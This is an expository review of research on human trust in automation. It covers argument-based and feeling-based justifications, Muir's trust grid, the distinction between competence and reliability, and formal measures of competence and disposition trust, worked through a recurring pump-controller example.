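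An argument of this kind has a claim, some evidence for it, an assumption that links the two, and conditions that would defeat it. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin identified these parts in everyday arguments in 1958. The day operator's argument might go like this:

- Claim: the controller will probably hold the flow today.
- Evidence: it did so on 95 of the last 100 shifts.
- Link: today's shift will be like those.
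- Conditions of rebuttal: unless the shift includes a start-up, someone has replaced a pump, or a flow sensor has failed.

The conditions of rebuttal matter most, because she uses them to decide when to set the evidence aside. Suppose that 10 of the 100 shifts included a start-up, and that the controller held the flow on 6 of those and on 89 of the other 90. Its success rate is then 60 per cent on shifts with a start-up and about 99 per cent on the rest. If today's schedule includes a start-up, the overall figure of 95 per cent is true but misleading, and she should expect something nearer 60. Even that figure is uncertain, because with only ten start-ups on record, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly nine-tenths.

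An operator who expected a 95 per cent success rate on every shift would be right on average, but she would trust the controller slightly too little on ordinary shifts and far too much during start-ups. The model therefore treats overtrust and undertrust as temporary states. According to Wang and Pinto, people misjudge a decision aid because they don't understand the conditions under which it does well or badly, not because they have a steady tendency to trust too much or too little. Teaching operators about start-ups would therefore help much more than telling them to raise or lower their trust in the controller.

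Nobody can list every condition of rebuttal. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* probably had not considered that the antenna cable might come loose, but comparing the two receivers would have guarded against failures they had not thought of.

Lee and See question more broadly whether trust develops through arguments and calculations, though they accept that these are useful for working out how much a person ought to trust a system. Studies find that expert decision-makers seldom calculate consciously or compare all the alternatives. The day operator may never have thought through the four steps above. The model describes what she could say in defence of her trust, and perhaps what she should check before relying on it.

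### Trust in how a system reasons and trust in its record

An argument for trusting a system may rely on evidence about how the system works or how well it has performed. Jacovi and colleagues call trust "intrinsic" when it comes from the system's reasoning and "extrinsic" when it comes from the system's behaviour. They illustrate intrinsic trust with a doctor who cites respectable studies for her advice, and extrinsic trust with a doctor who has a long history of correct diagnoses or who trained at a school known for rigorous examinations.

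Intrinsic trust requires the user to understand how the system really reaches its decisions, and to find that this agrees with the user's own idea of how such decisions should be made. A system can be simple and still fail the second condition. Suppose the controller follows a single rule, to speed up the second pump whenever the flow drops below a set level. A visitor to the plant could understand the rule at once but would gain no intrinsic trust from it without knowing whether it was a good rule. The day operator knows how the pumps behave, so she can approve of the rule or object to it. Her objections can be as modest as that of a user mentioned by Jacovi and colleagues, who knows only that a program judging a text should not base its decision on the number of commas.

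In the doctor example, Jacovi and colleagues say that the patient need not understand the studies, and only has to see that they are respectable and agree with the doctor's claims. But the patient is then relying on the studies' reputation, which is an outward sign much like the doctor's degree, so this sort of intrinsic trust rests partly on extrinsic trust in somebody else.

Extrinsic trust amounts to trust in the evaluation. The day operator's log is good evidence only if it records every drop in flow, it covers the kinds of shift she will face, and the plant has not changed much since. "Held the flow" must also be a good measure of what she cares about, which is a usable batch. A special test can do better than the log on a narrow question. She would learn a lot from fifty simulated start-ups about whether to hand over a start-up, but little about ordinary shifts.

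She might also rely on the word of an engineer who has inspected the controller. Jacovi and colleagues count this as extrinsic trust "by proxy", and they leave the question of which experts deserve trust to research on trust between people. Experts can also be wrong about whether to trust a system. Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists developed unwarranted trust even though they understood some of the models' mathematics.

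An operator who only takes the engineer's word may still have a justification for trusting the system. Kappel (2014) argues in *Believing on Trust* that a belief held on trust can be justified, and can even count as knowledge, given certain facts about the people in the social system that supplies it. This seems right for most explicit justifications in a workplace. The day operator did not compile the whole log herself, so even her best evidence depends on her colleagues' entries.

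### Four rationales for trusting AI systems

People who encounter a new AI product often cannot consult a log or an engineer. Inie (2024), in *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?*, asked more than 450 people from over 30 countries to choose between imaginary systems and explain their choices. The survey ran in November and December 2023 and covered eight product types, mostly as pairs of similar systems, each described in under 80 words. One pair was a driverless lorry and a driverless overnight bus. Another was a program that checks speech for signs of dementia and one that examines photographs of skin.

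For each pair, participants said which system they would sooner trust for their own use and which would give its users better output. They could then write down why. Inie ignored the choices and analysed the written answers, of which there were about 3,000. The analysis began with some 80 labels, such as "accuracy" and "risk of bias", and ended with four rationales, or lines of reasoning:

- human favouritism
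- the black box
- OPSEC
- "wicked world, tame computers"

"OPSEC" is a military abbreviation for operations security, the practice of keeping useful information from an adversary. Planners call messy problems "wicked" and well-defined problems "tame".

Some answers gave reasons both for and against trusting a system. A young woman in South Africa disliked a system's data collection on privacy grounds, but thought the data would make the system more accurate. In the argument model, the data collection is one piece of evidence that bears on two claims but supports only one of them.

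The study is useful for finding reasons people give, but it doesn't reliably show how common those reasons are. Giving reasons was optional, and participants gave fewer than half of the more than 7,000 possible answers to the two "why" questions across eight product types. The instructions also defined trusting a system's output as thinking it would be more correct or more helpful, which probably encouraged people to write about competence. The products did not exist, so nobody could have had the kind of feeling about them that the night operator has about his controller.

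### Analogy and feeling

Lee and See describe three processes by which people turn information into trust. In the analytic process, a person weighs evidence, much as in the argument model. In the analogical process, a person places the system in a category and gives it the trust they associate with that category. The affective process is an emotional response to the system meeting or violating expectations, including ones the person was not aware of having.

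Someone who trusts an engineer they have never met because engineers have to be educated and regulated is using the analogical process. The night operator uses it if he trusts the controller because an older one of the same make worked well for him. His justification is explicit if he can give that reason, and implicit if he only notices that the new controller seems familiar.

Rules and hearsay can also lead people to trust a system. People tend to respond more slowly to an alarm that has given false warnings, but in a 1995 experiment by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller, reported by Lee and See, hearsay that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this effect. The hearsay did not make the alarm more reliable, so any trust it restored was unwarranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense. Lee and See add that trust based on a category can collapse when conditions become abnormal, because the assurances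 that came with the category no longer apply.

They regard feeling as the most important of the three processes. In their model, all three influence one another, but feeling affects analysis more than the reverse. For example, an uneasy operator will search the log for failures, but reading it may do little to reassure her.

Their main evidence is a series of experiments with a simple gambling task. Some players had damage to part of the frontal lobes that left their reasoning intact but impaired their emotions. These patients chose badly, ignoring long-term losses. Players without brain damage began to sweat slightly before risky choices, and started to avoid them, before they could say which choices were risky. This seems to show that a feeling can guide people's choices before they can explain them. However, Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players more closely in 2004 and found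 that those who chose well could nearly always say something useful about which options were better. Along with the feeling, the players in the original experiments may have had knowledge that the experimenters' questions did not reveal.

The gambling task also didn't involve trusting a machine. A brain-imaging study by Rilling and colleagues, which Lee and See also cite, is slightly more relevant because participants played a game with both people and computers, in which each side could cooperate or defect. One brain region became active when either a person or a computer cooperated, while another responded only when the partner was a person. So part of the emotional response to a cooperative partner may carry over to machines, but probably not all of it.

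### Implicit attitudes to automation

Psychologists use the implicit association test to try to measure feelings that people cannot report. Participants sort words or pictures as fast as they can using two keys. "Automation" shares a key with "good" in one round and with "bad" in another. If someone sorts faster when "automation" shares a key with "good", psychologists say they have a favourable implicit attitude to automation.

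Merritt and colleagues (2013), in *I Trust It, but I Don't Know Why*, used this test to predict trust, along with a questionnaire about people's general readiness to trust machines. Participants then did an X-ray screening task with an automated aid whose performance was sometimes clearly good, sometimes clearly poor, and sometimes hard to judge. The two attitude measures did not correlate significantly. When the aid's performance was hard to judge, people with a more favourable implicit attitude trusted it more, whatever they had said on the questionnaire. When its errors were obvious, people who scored high on both measures trusted it more.

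If this is right, implicit attitudes have an independent effect when the evidence is unclear, as it often is for an operator with a new controller. Merritt and colleagues conclude that users may be unable to report accurately why they trust a system as much as they do. They also suggest that designers might use implicit attitudes to bring trust to the right level. This is a little worrying, because the same method would also work on a bad system, and trust produced this way would be unwarranted even if it happened to reach the right level.

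A person's score on the implicit association test can change noticeably from one sitting to the next, and psychologists have long disagreed about how well the scores predict behaviour. The standard test also compares automation with an alternative, so the result depends on which alternative the experimenter chooses. An operator who resents help from colleagues might seem fond of automation if the alternative were "human help".

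Inconsistent scores also make it hard to tell whether implicit and explicit attitudes are separate, because noise in either measure weakens the observed correlation. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' consistencies, where 1 means perfectly consistent. If the test had a consistency of 0.5 and the questionnaire 0.8, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as about 0.25, which a small study could easily miss.

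Koch (2017), in *Implicit Vs Explicit Measures of Trust in Human Robot Interaction*, found a weak negative relationship between implicit and explicit attitudes to robots among 53 people. With a sample of that size, chance alone will often produce a correlation as far from zero as –0.2, so the result shows little more than that the two measures did not agree closely. Researchers still try to measure implicit attitudes because self-report has its own limits. *Testing Implicit Attitudes Toward Prospective Military Reconnaissance Robots* (2025) describes a version of the implicit test for remotely piloted military robots, and cites as a reason that most research on whether soldiers accept robots relies only on what soldiers say.

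### First impressions of faces

In *Proto-trust and trust attribution*, Fell and Bruza (2022) offer a theory of where the feeling of trust comes from. They think people constantly predict what will happen around them and have an emotional sense, which they call "proto-trust", of how far their surroundings meet implicit standards of safety. Proto-trust becomes trust in a particular person or machine only when someone attributes the feeling to them. The attribution can be wrong. For example, a night operator who feels at ease because the plant is quiet might credit the controller.

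To test the theory, Fell and Bruza showed 270 people a computer-generated face designed to look trustworthy, untrustworthy or neutral. After seeing it for one second, participants rated their trust from 0 to 100, then spent 45 seconds writing down reasons. Some had to explain why the face looked trustworthy, some why it looked untrustworthy, and some could defend whichever view they had taken. Participants then saw the face again and rated it after careful thought. Fell and Bruza expected that finding reasons would amplify the original feeling.

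The three faces and three kinds of prompt made nine groups. Trust changed significantly in only one of them, falling among people who saw the untrustworthy face and had to say why it looked untrustworthy. It rose among people who saw the trustworthy face and had to say why it looked trustworthy, but the rise was not quite significant.

This is weak support for the theory. Even if reasons had no effect, nine tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold would have a 37 per cent chance of producing at least one significant result. In the group where trust fell, the drop came mainly from people whose first ratings were high, and unusually high ratings tend to fall the second time anyway.

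The written reasons are more informative. About half the participants mentioned the face's expression, and about half mentioned particular features. Eighteen per cent referred to a general sense that they could not explain, and 17 per cent to their own emotional reaction. So most people could give some reason even for a judgement made in a second.

It is unclear how much of this applies to machines. People can judge whether a face looks trustworthy after seeing it for 33 milliseconds, but an automated system such as a pump controller has no face to judge. The participants also had nothing at stake, so by Lee and See's definition they could not have trusted the faces. The findings might extend to robots or on-screen assistants with human features. Fell and Bruza believe that the same feeling arises when people notice an automated system's errors, but their experiment did not test this. It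 does suggest that, in studies of trust in machines, asking people for reasons may change the trust they then report.

### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

People readily give reasons that had nothing to do with their choices. In a demonstration that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers said which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when explaining their choice.

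Similarly, the day operator cites the log, but she might actually trust the controller because she likes its display. Researchers could check this with a version of the test that Jacovi and colleagues proposed, by showing her a log with a worse record and changing nothing else. If her trust did not change, the record was not its cause, even if she believed it was. Inie's survey included a partial version of such a test. Participants saw either a technical description of each system or one that sounded like an excited news story, and the description affected how some of them judged the systems.

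People can also have explicit evidence against a system and still rely on it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* recounts how operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system fired on a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 Iraq War, killing three aircrew. The operators followed the system's classification of the aircraft as threats, although they had seen that some of its displays were wrong. This is evidence about reliance, not trust, but it suggests that people who can state a good reason for doubt may still not act on it.

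Stated reasons are still useful. If the log is accurate, it supports trusting the controller on ordinary shifts, whether or not it persuaded the day operator. The main advantage of an explicit justification is that other people can find the mistakes in it. The operator's manager can check the log, and a colleague can point out that it includes few start-ups.

### When a feeling is good evidence

The night operator's feeling has no such advantage, but it may reflect information that isn't in the log. Lee and See quote a boiler operator whom Zuboff interviewed after computers had taken over the controls. He used to know how the boiler was running from its sounds and the colour of the fire, and other men mentioned informative smells. He felt uncomfortable away from these signs, which was reasonable because they had varied with the state of the boiler.

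A feeling can also summarize many past cases. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (2021) presents a computer model of people who use an automated assistant to search images from a drone. The model bases each decision on its memory of earlier ones, and its internal estimate of the assistant's reliability closely resembled the ratings people gave. A sensible level of trust can therefore come from accumulated experience without explicit argument, although the result does not prove that people's feelings arise in the same way.

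The night operator's feeling is good evidence only if he has seen the controller fail as well as succeed, and has found out each time how the shift went. If the plant never starts up at night, his feeling may be excellent evidence about ordinary running but no evidence about a start-up. He may not notice where one ends and the other begins, because a feeling doesn't come with conditions of rebuttal. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had years of experience with their receiver, but apparently very little of it involved a receiver that had lost its signal.

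He could test his feeling by writing down, before each shift, whether he expects the controller to cope, then comparing his notes with the log. Suppose he has doubts about 10 shifts out of 100, and the controller fails on 4 of those but on only 1 of the other 90. His feeling would then be a better guide to any particular shift than the overall figure of 95 per cent, and he would have a record to show his manager.

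## A cognitive model that derives trust from perceived competence

The day operator's log and the night operator's feeling are both evidence about how well the controller does its job. In a cognitive model of trust, an operator watches the controller, or hears about it from colleagues, and judges its competence at a certain task under certain conditions. This perceived competence mainly determines how far she trusts the controller with that task. The model is cognitive because it explains trust by what a person believes about the machine rather than directly by how the machine behaves.

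Researchers can test the model by changing the controller without changing the operator's judgement of its competence. Her trust should then hardly change. A more attractive display, for example, should increase her trust only if she takes it as a sign of better control. Because the model derives trust mainly, not entirely, from perceived competence, people who judge the controller equally competent can still feel differently about it.

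This report assembles the model from the work of several researchers, none of whom proposed it in this form. Muir supplied the link from perceived competence to trust. The order of the steps, from information to belief to trust, follows Lee and See, who built on Ajzen and Fishbein. The cognitive scientists Rino Falcone and Cristiano Castelfranchi tied trust to a specific goal in their 2001 theory. The pump examples that follow are this report's own.

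### Muir's grid

Muir built her model from two theories of trust between people. Barber described trust as the expectation of competence, duty and persistence, where persistence means that the natural and moral order will carry on as before. Rempel and colleagues thought that the basis for such expectations changes as a relationship matures. At first, people rely on *predictability*, meaning that the partner has acted consistently. Later they rely on *dependability*, a judgement of the partner's character rather than of particular acts. Finally they have *faith*, which extends their trust beyond the evidence to situations the couple has never faced.

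Muir combined the two theories in a grid that pairs each expectation with each kind of ground for holding it. *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) reproduces the whole grid. The version below shortens Muir's wording, keeps only the physical part of persistence, and adds a row for the pump controller.

| Expectation | Predictability (of acts) | Dependability (of dispositions) | Faith (in motives) |
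|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Events follow natural laws | Nature is lawful | Natural laws will not change |
| Technical competence | Its behaviour is predictable | It has a dependable nature | It will go on being dependable |
| Technical competence of the pump controller | Whenever the flow dipped, it brought the flow back | It is good at holding the flow | It will hold the flow in conditions I have not seen it face |
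| Fiduciary responsibility | It consistently acts responsibly | It has a responsible nature | It will go on being responsible |

In her first weeks, the operator knows only what the controller has done. When the flow dipped, for example, it sped up the second pump and the flow recovered. After some months she stops thinking about single dips and credits the controller with a general quality, as she might call a colleague careful. Then the plant takes on a thicker liquid that the controller has never pumped. She cannot predict how it will do from its past acts or from the quality she inferred from them, so if she leaves it in charge she is acting on faith. All three columns concern the future, but they differ in how far that future may depart from what she has already seen. Muir expected trust in a new machine to develop in the same order as Rempel's stages, but her own experiments did not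 support this.

The rest of the grid depends on persistence, even though persistence may look too obvious to mention. In the argument the operator could give for her trust, persistence links the past shifts in the log to tonight's.

According to Jieun Lee, Muir took fiduciary responsibility to mean the expectation that human motives are reliable, so it concerns the people behind the machine. Muir and Moray therefore predicted that competence would describe trust in machines better than responsibility would.

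Muir also divided competence into types. Barber had included expert knowledge, technical facility and everyday routine performance in it, and Muir combined this idea with the engineer Jens Rasmussen's distinction between behaviour based on skill, on rules and on knowledge. A controller shows something like skill when it makes small, continual corrections to a steady flow, and it follows rules when it runs through a start-up sequence. It would need knowledge, in Rasmussen's sense, to work out from the layout of the plant what to do about a leak that no rule covers. Operators can know that a simple controller lacks this knowledge without considering it any less competent on an ordinary shift.

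The grid has no rule for combining its cells into an amount of trust. The competence row is also oddly worded, because nothing in it refers to doing the job well. A machine can behave predictably, and be certain to keep doing so, while everything it produces is useless.

### Competence and reliability

*Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a 2003 review for the European air traffic management agency EUROCONTROL, gives a better explanation of Muir's machine competence, as the extent to which the machine does its job properly. More exactly, competence is how well a system can do a given task under given conditions, by the standard of whoever needs it done. Reliability is how consistently the system performs without failure.

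A controller can be perfectly reliable and have no competence. In the simulated pasteurisation plant that Jieun Lee reprogrammed from Muir and Moray's original, milk that reaches between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius goes to the output vat. Hotter milk goes to waste, and cooler milk goes back to the start. A pump controller could run for years without a breakdown but always pump a little too fast, so that the milk leaves the heater at 66 degrees. Its operator could predict exactly what it would do on every shift, but the plant would never produce any pasteurised milk.

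A rival controller might be out of action for a fifth of the time but get 98 per cent of the milk to the right temperature while it runs. It would deliver about 78 per cent of what a perfect controller would. A sensible operator would prefer it, but would want someone nearby who could restart it.

The distinction between reliability and competence blurs when people measure reliability as the share of correct outputs, because the result depends on what they count as correct. The controller that keeps to its set speed but underheats the milk scores 100 per cent if the engineers count shifts at the set speed, but zero if they count litres of pasteurised milk, which is a measure of competence. Breakdowns can also reduce competence. A controller that fails every few hours may be very good at running the pumps for ten minutes but hopeless at running them for a whole shift.

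Writers on trust disagree about whether to separate reliability from competence. Sheridan's 1988 list of seven causes of trust begins with reliability and has no entry for competence, although robustness and usefulness come close. The EUROCONTROL review lists twelve dimensions of trust, including reliability and competence as separate entries. Lee and See group both under performance, even when they classify the work of Mishra, who in 1996 reviewed the literature, interviewed 33 managers and listed competency and reliability separately.

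Putting consistency and good performance under one heading does little harm as long as machines that run consistently also do their jobs well, which is usually true of equipment that people keep using. But it could mislead a researcher who uses a questionnaire. An operator of the underheating controller could honestly give it top marks for reliability, and anyone who averaged her answers would conclude that she thought it fairly good.

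Short-Term Conflict Alert, which warns air traffic control staff when two aircraft may come too close to each other, is a real case of the opposite kind. The EUROCONTROL review reports that staff had come to accept and rely on it despite its known reliability problems. According to the review, this is because people trust automation if they understand its limits and can clearly see its benefits. A system that often sounds needlessly may still be good at what staff most want from it, catching a conflict they have missed. But the case is better evidence of acceptance than of trust, because the word "trust" did not appear in any of the reports on the system that the reviewers consulted.

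### Why competence belongs to a task and a condition

In *Trust in Technology*, McKnight, Carter and Clay (2009) quote Mayer and colleagues' definition of ability as the skills and characteristics that give someone influence "within some specific domain". The restriction to a domain is necessary because a single figure for a system's competence depends on which tasks the system has been doing.

The controller in the day operator's log held the flow on 95 per cent of shifts overall because start-ups were rare. At a plant that starts up on every other shift, the same controller would manage about 79 per cent, halfway between its rates for ordinary shifts and for start-ups. A second controller that held the flow on 90 per cent of shifts of either kind would be worse at the day operator's plant but better at the other one. Which controller is more competent therefore depends on the work it will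 do.

Lee and See use two terms for how closely a person's trust follows such differences. Trust with high *functional specificity* distinguishes between a system's functions and modes, so an operator might trust the controller with steady running but not a start-up. Trust with high *temporal specificity* follows changes in capability from moment to moment. An operator whose trust has neither applies one settled opinion of the controller to everything it does.

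Judging a machine as a whole is sometimes reasonable. A controller that is poor at steady running because it has a cheap flow sensor will probably be poor at start-ups too, since it uses the same sensor for both. Muir's dependability column seems to require a judgement of the whole. Jieun Lee describes dependability as how far operators can rely on the capability of the entire machine, not on specific components. This is in tension with the competence row, which is about doing a particular job. The two are compatible if the operator extends her judgement only to tasks that use the same parts and methods. If she has seen the controller hold a steady flow, she has good evidence about how it would hold a slightly faster one and almost none about whether it would notice a leak.

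An operator can also define the conditions too narrowly. If she checks how the controller does on wet Tuesdays just after a filter change, her log may contain one such shift or none. Tonight's shift belongs to many classes of shift with different success rates, and she can't tell from the log alone which class to use. Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem. It makes sense to separate only the conditions that affect how the controller works, such as a start-up but presumably not the day of the week. To identify those conditions, she needs some understanding of the machine as well as its record.

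### Competence trust and disposition trust

In Falcone and Castelfranchi's theory, one agent trusts another to achieve a particular goal, and this trust consists of several beliefs. *Competence trust* is the belief that the other agent is able to achieve the goal, and *disposition trust* is the belief that it is willing to. A decision to delegate also involves a belief about dependence, either that the trustor needs the other agent or only that she would do better with it.

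Falcone and Castelfranchi described these beliefs informally. The computer scientists Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017) expressed them mathematically in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*. They want software to calculate how much people and robots trust one another, and whether that trust is too high. They distinguish cognitive trust from trust based on credentials, such as a password, and from trust based only on experience, such as an online seller's ratings. Cognitive trust also depends on what the trustor thinks is going on in the other agent's mind.

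They illustrate it with a two-player game. Alice has 10 dollars and Bob has 5. If Alice gives Bob her money, he can turn the 15 dollars into 40, and then either split the 40 equally or keep it all. Alice knows that Bob is able to share, so her competence trust in him is complete, but she may doubt that he is willing. If she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that Bob is the sort of person who shares, her disposition trust is 0.7. She can then expect to end up with 14 dollars on average if she gives him her money, compared with 10 if she keeps it.

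To apply the idea to less certain abilities, the trustor first lists the states the world might be in and says how likely she thinks each one is. She then estimates the chance of success in each state under each *intention* that the trustee could have. An intention here is just a plan of action. The degree of trust is an average over the states, weighted by her beliefs:

- Competence trust = Σ b(s) × max P(s, x)
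- Disposition trust = Σ b(s) × min P(s, x)

In these formulas, b(s) is her belief that the world is in state s, and P(s, x) is the chance of success in that state if the trustee follows plan x. Competence trust uses the best plan available to the trustee in each state, while disposition trust uses the worst plan the trustee might really follow. Huang and Kwiatkowska use these formulas to check whether trust is at least a given level, and swap the maximum and the minimum to check whether it is at most that level. In a longer paper of the same name, Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019) call the result a "subjective, belief-weighted expectation".

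For a pump controller, the plans can be its control modes. Suppose it has a steady mode, which prioritizes flow, and an economy mode, which saves electricity. The operator cannot see whether the flow sensor is clean, but she thinks it probably is. The last two columns show her estimates of the chance that the controller holds the flow for a whole shift.

| State of the sensor | Her belief | Steady mode | Economy mode |
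|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Dirty | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Steady mode is better in both states, so her competence trust is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.80, which matches the rough estimate of eight in ten she would have given. If the controller may switch itself to economy mode when electricity is expensive, her disposition trust is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.58. A technician could raise her disposition trust to 0.80 by locking the controller in steady mode, although this would not make it more capable. Huang and Kwiatkowska do not discuss controllers this simple, but the example fits their definitions because they treat an intention as a strategy for choosing actions.

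The operator can treat the two numbers as upper and lower bounds on the controller's chance of holding the flow. If the controller uses economy mode on one shift in ten, regardless of the sensor, its chance on any given shift is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.58, or about 0.78. Disposition trust ignores how rarely the controller uses economy mode, and would still be 0.58 if that happened once a year. Such caution may suit someone who cannot risk losing a single batch, but it is too pessimistic to describe what most people would expect from the controller.

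The formulas also allow an exact definition of overtrust, which Huang and Kwiatkowska define as a degree of trust above the properly calibrated level. Suppose sensors at this plant are actually dirty 40 per cent of the time. The correct figure for competence is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.65, so the operator's 0.80 is too high. Her estimates of how well the controller works in each state are correct, but she underestimates how often the sensors are dirty.

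Huang and Kwiatkowska also formalise dependence. A trustor weakly depends on a trustee if her disposition trust is higher than the chance of success when she does nothing. If the flow would hold by itself on 40 per cent of shifts, a disposition trust of 0.58 meets the condition. But the definition leaves out whether she could do better by running the pumps herself, which a real operator would also want to know.

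Under Lee and See's definitions, all of these numbers measure beliefs, not trust. An operator's attitude depends on what she has at stake, and the formulas don't include stakes. Huang and Kwiatkowska account for stakes only indirectly, by saying that the level of trust a person requires depends on the context. With the same value of 0.80, the operator might let the controller run on its own with water in a test but not with a full batch of milk.

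The formulas are not meant to describe how people think. Huang and Kwiatkowska prove that no program can check every statement in their full logical language, and they obtain workable procedures only by restricting it. But an operator's reasoning plausibly has the same structure as the formulas. She has some idea of what might be wrong and how well the controller would cope, and she gives more weight to the possibilities she thinks are more likely.

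### Other proposed bases of trust

Competence is one of several qualities on which people might base their trust. Mayer and colleagues' model has three: ability, integrity and benevolence. People with integrity keep to principles the trustor finds acceptable, and benevolent people want to do the trustor good.

Lee and See use performance, process and purpose, which John Lee and Neville Moray proposed for automation in 1992. Performance is what the automation does and has done. Process is how it works, in particular whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why the designers built it, and whether people are using it as intended.

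McKnight and colleagues replace Mayer's three qualities with counterparts for technology. Ability becomes functionality, which means having the features a task requires. Integrity becomes reliability, and benevolence becomes helpfulness. The first four rows of the table follow Lee and See's comparison, and the last follows McKnight and colleagues' pairings.

| Authors | What the trustee can do | How the trustee operates | What the trustee is for, or wants |
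|---|---|---|---|
| Barber | Technical competence | Persistence | Fiduciary responsibility |
| Rempel and colleagues | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
| Mayer and colleagues | Ability | Integrity | Benevolence |
| Lee and See | Performance | Process | Purpose |
| McKnight and colleagues | Functionality | Reliability | Helpfulness |

The terms match only roughly. Lee and See count reliability as part of performance, while McKnight and colleagues treat it as the machine's version of integrity, because a machine shows consistency by operating as its designers intended.

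A bigger discrepancy is that Lee and See sort Barber's expectations and Rempel's stages into the same three columns, pairing competence with predictability and responsibility with faith, whereas Muir had crossed the two sets in a grid. In Muir's grid, an operator can have faith in a machine's competence, for example when leaving it to pump an unfamiliar liquid. Lee and See's arrangement has no obvious place for this because they connect faith with purpose. Muir's version seems better here, since people go beyond the evidence about abilities as well as motives.

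### Whether the other bases reduce to competence

There is a good case that trust in a simple machine depends only on its competence. McKnight and colleagues point out that technology has no will, so trust in it must concern what it can do. In their example, a pilot who must hand over the controls weighs the co-pilot's willingness to fly against the autopilot's capability. The pilot would surely consider the co-pilot's ability too, but the point about the autopilot is right. McKnight and colleagues add that competence is often the main concern even among people, since almost every brain surgeon will try to operate well but not all of them have the skill.

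Process and purpose may then matter only as evidence of competence. The operator cares whether the controller's rule suits a start-up because a controller with a suitable rule will probably hold the flow. She cares what the designers built it for because machines tend to do best at the jobs they were made for. Lee and See come close to saying this. They describe process partly as whether the algorithms can achieve the operator's goals, and note that people can estimate performance by understanding the process, and infer the process from what the designers intended. The formulas for competence and disposition trust also support this. If a controller has only one mode, its best plan is also its worst, so the two kinds of trust are equal.

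The reduction leaves out information the user needs when a machine serves someone else. Suppose the plant's owner, who pays for the electricity, set up the economy mode. On expensive days the controller lets the flow drop because the owner wanted it to. A defender of the reduction can consistently say that the controller is less competent at the operator's task on those days, but this omits why the flow drops, which she needs to know. Compare a controller that has lost the flow on 10 shifts in 100 because its sensor fails at random with one that has lost it equally often because of economy mode. If electricity prices double, the controller with the faulty sensor will probably still lose the flow on about one shift in ten, while the one with economy mode may lose it on many more. The remedies also differ, because a technician can replace a sensor but only the owner can decide to give up the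 savings.

Programs that recommend products in online shops are a more familiar case. McKnight and colleagues mention a 2005 study in which Wang and Benbasat applied the concepts of ability, benevolence and integrity to trust in such programs. A shopper might be sure that the program can find the best camera for her, but doubt that it will show her that camera if the shop earns more from another. In Falcone and Castelfranchi's terms, she has high competence trust and low disposition trust. Although the program has no will, her doubt makes sense because its recommendations can reflect the will of the shop.

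McKnight and colleagues define helpfulness as the technology providing adequate and responsive help, for example through a help menu. This is only competence at a different task, explaining the product, and it does not capture her doubt, because a program could have an excellent help menu and still favour the seller. By translating benevolence as helpfulness, McKnight and colleagues drop the question of whose interests the technology serves and make it look as if only capability is left to judge.

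Integrity raises a different problem for the claim that trust follows from competence. A controller might hold the flow very well but discharge hot waste into a river to do it. The operator would not doubt its competence, but she might find its method unacceptable. One could say that a clean river is among her goals and that the controller is incompetent at achieving it, but if "competence" covers everything she cares about, the claim becomes almost empty. It may be more accurate to say that she trusts the controller to hold the flow but morally objects to using it.

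Lee and See also have a practical reason for keeping the bases of trust separate. They cite research on trust between people which found that trust can be quite stable when it has several bases and volatile when it has only one. An operator who understands why the controller's rule works may lose less trust after a bad shift than a colleague who knows only its record. This is weaker evidence against reducing trust to perceived competence than it appears, because understanding the process is additional evidence of competence, and a person with more evidence for an estimate has good reason to revise it less after a failure. The model must still account for how sure people are of their estimates, because an operator who is certain of an eight-in-ten estimate will react differently to a bad shift from one who is guessing.

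Reducing trust to perceived competence seems right for a machine that works in one way towards a goal its user has chosen, such as the pump controller locked in steady mode. If a machine's behaviour depends on what its owner or maker wants, the user also needs to judge their intentions. She may learn little about those from the machine's good performance until their interests diverge from hers.

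## How people form and revise a judgement of competence

An operator has some idea of how well a pump controller will perform before she first uses it. She may be inclined to think well of machines, or have heard about this one from a colleague. Once she starts using it, she revises her estimate, quickly if it was a guess and slowly if she had good evidence for it.

### Expectations before first use

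*Propensity to trust* is a person's general tendency to trust automation, regardless of the system. Researchers measure it by asking people questions such as whether they find it easy to trust machines to do their job.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 American adults a simulated AI assistant for three tasks: checking grammar, planning a trip and answering questions about pictures. Before each task, participants estimated how likely the assistant was to be right. Each extra point on a 1-to-5 scale of propensity to trust went with an estimate about 8 percentage points higher. So a trusting disposition may make people expect more of a machine, as well as making them comfortable with it. People who scored higher on a test of AI literacy also had higher expectations.

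Estimates also carried over between tasks. Someone whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues consider this irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since the same assistant did all three tasks, and a person could reasonably think that whatever makes it good at one helps with another.

Some questionnaires on propensity to trust measure something narrower than the name suggests. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) surveyed 711 people about police facial recognition and 227 about biometric payments, after showing them a short video of the technology. The questionnaire's statements covered perceived competence and risk, among other things. The scores therefore reflect what people expect of one technology they have just seen in a video, which is closer to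 a first impression than to a general tendency. Beltrão and colleagues say that the scores need to be interpreted in context.

People also form expectations from a machine's intended purpose. Lee and See point out that new automation often comes with a clear statement of its purpose but little history of performance. This may explain why trust did not develop in the order Muir predicted. In her experiments with Moray, faith mattered early, then dependability, then predictability. The operators had read a description of the automation's purpose before they saw it work. A label can have a similar effect. In research by Nass and Moon, people thought a television set showing only news had better content than one showing a variety of programmes.

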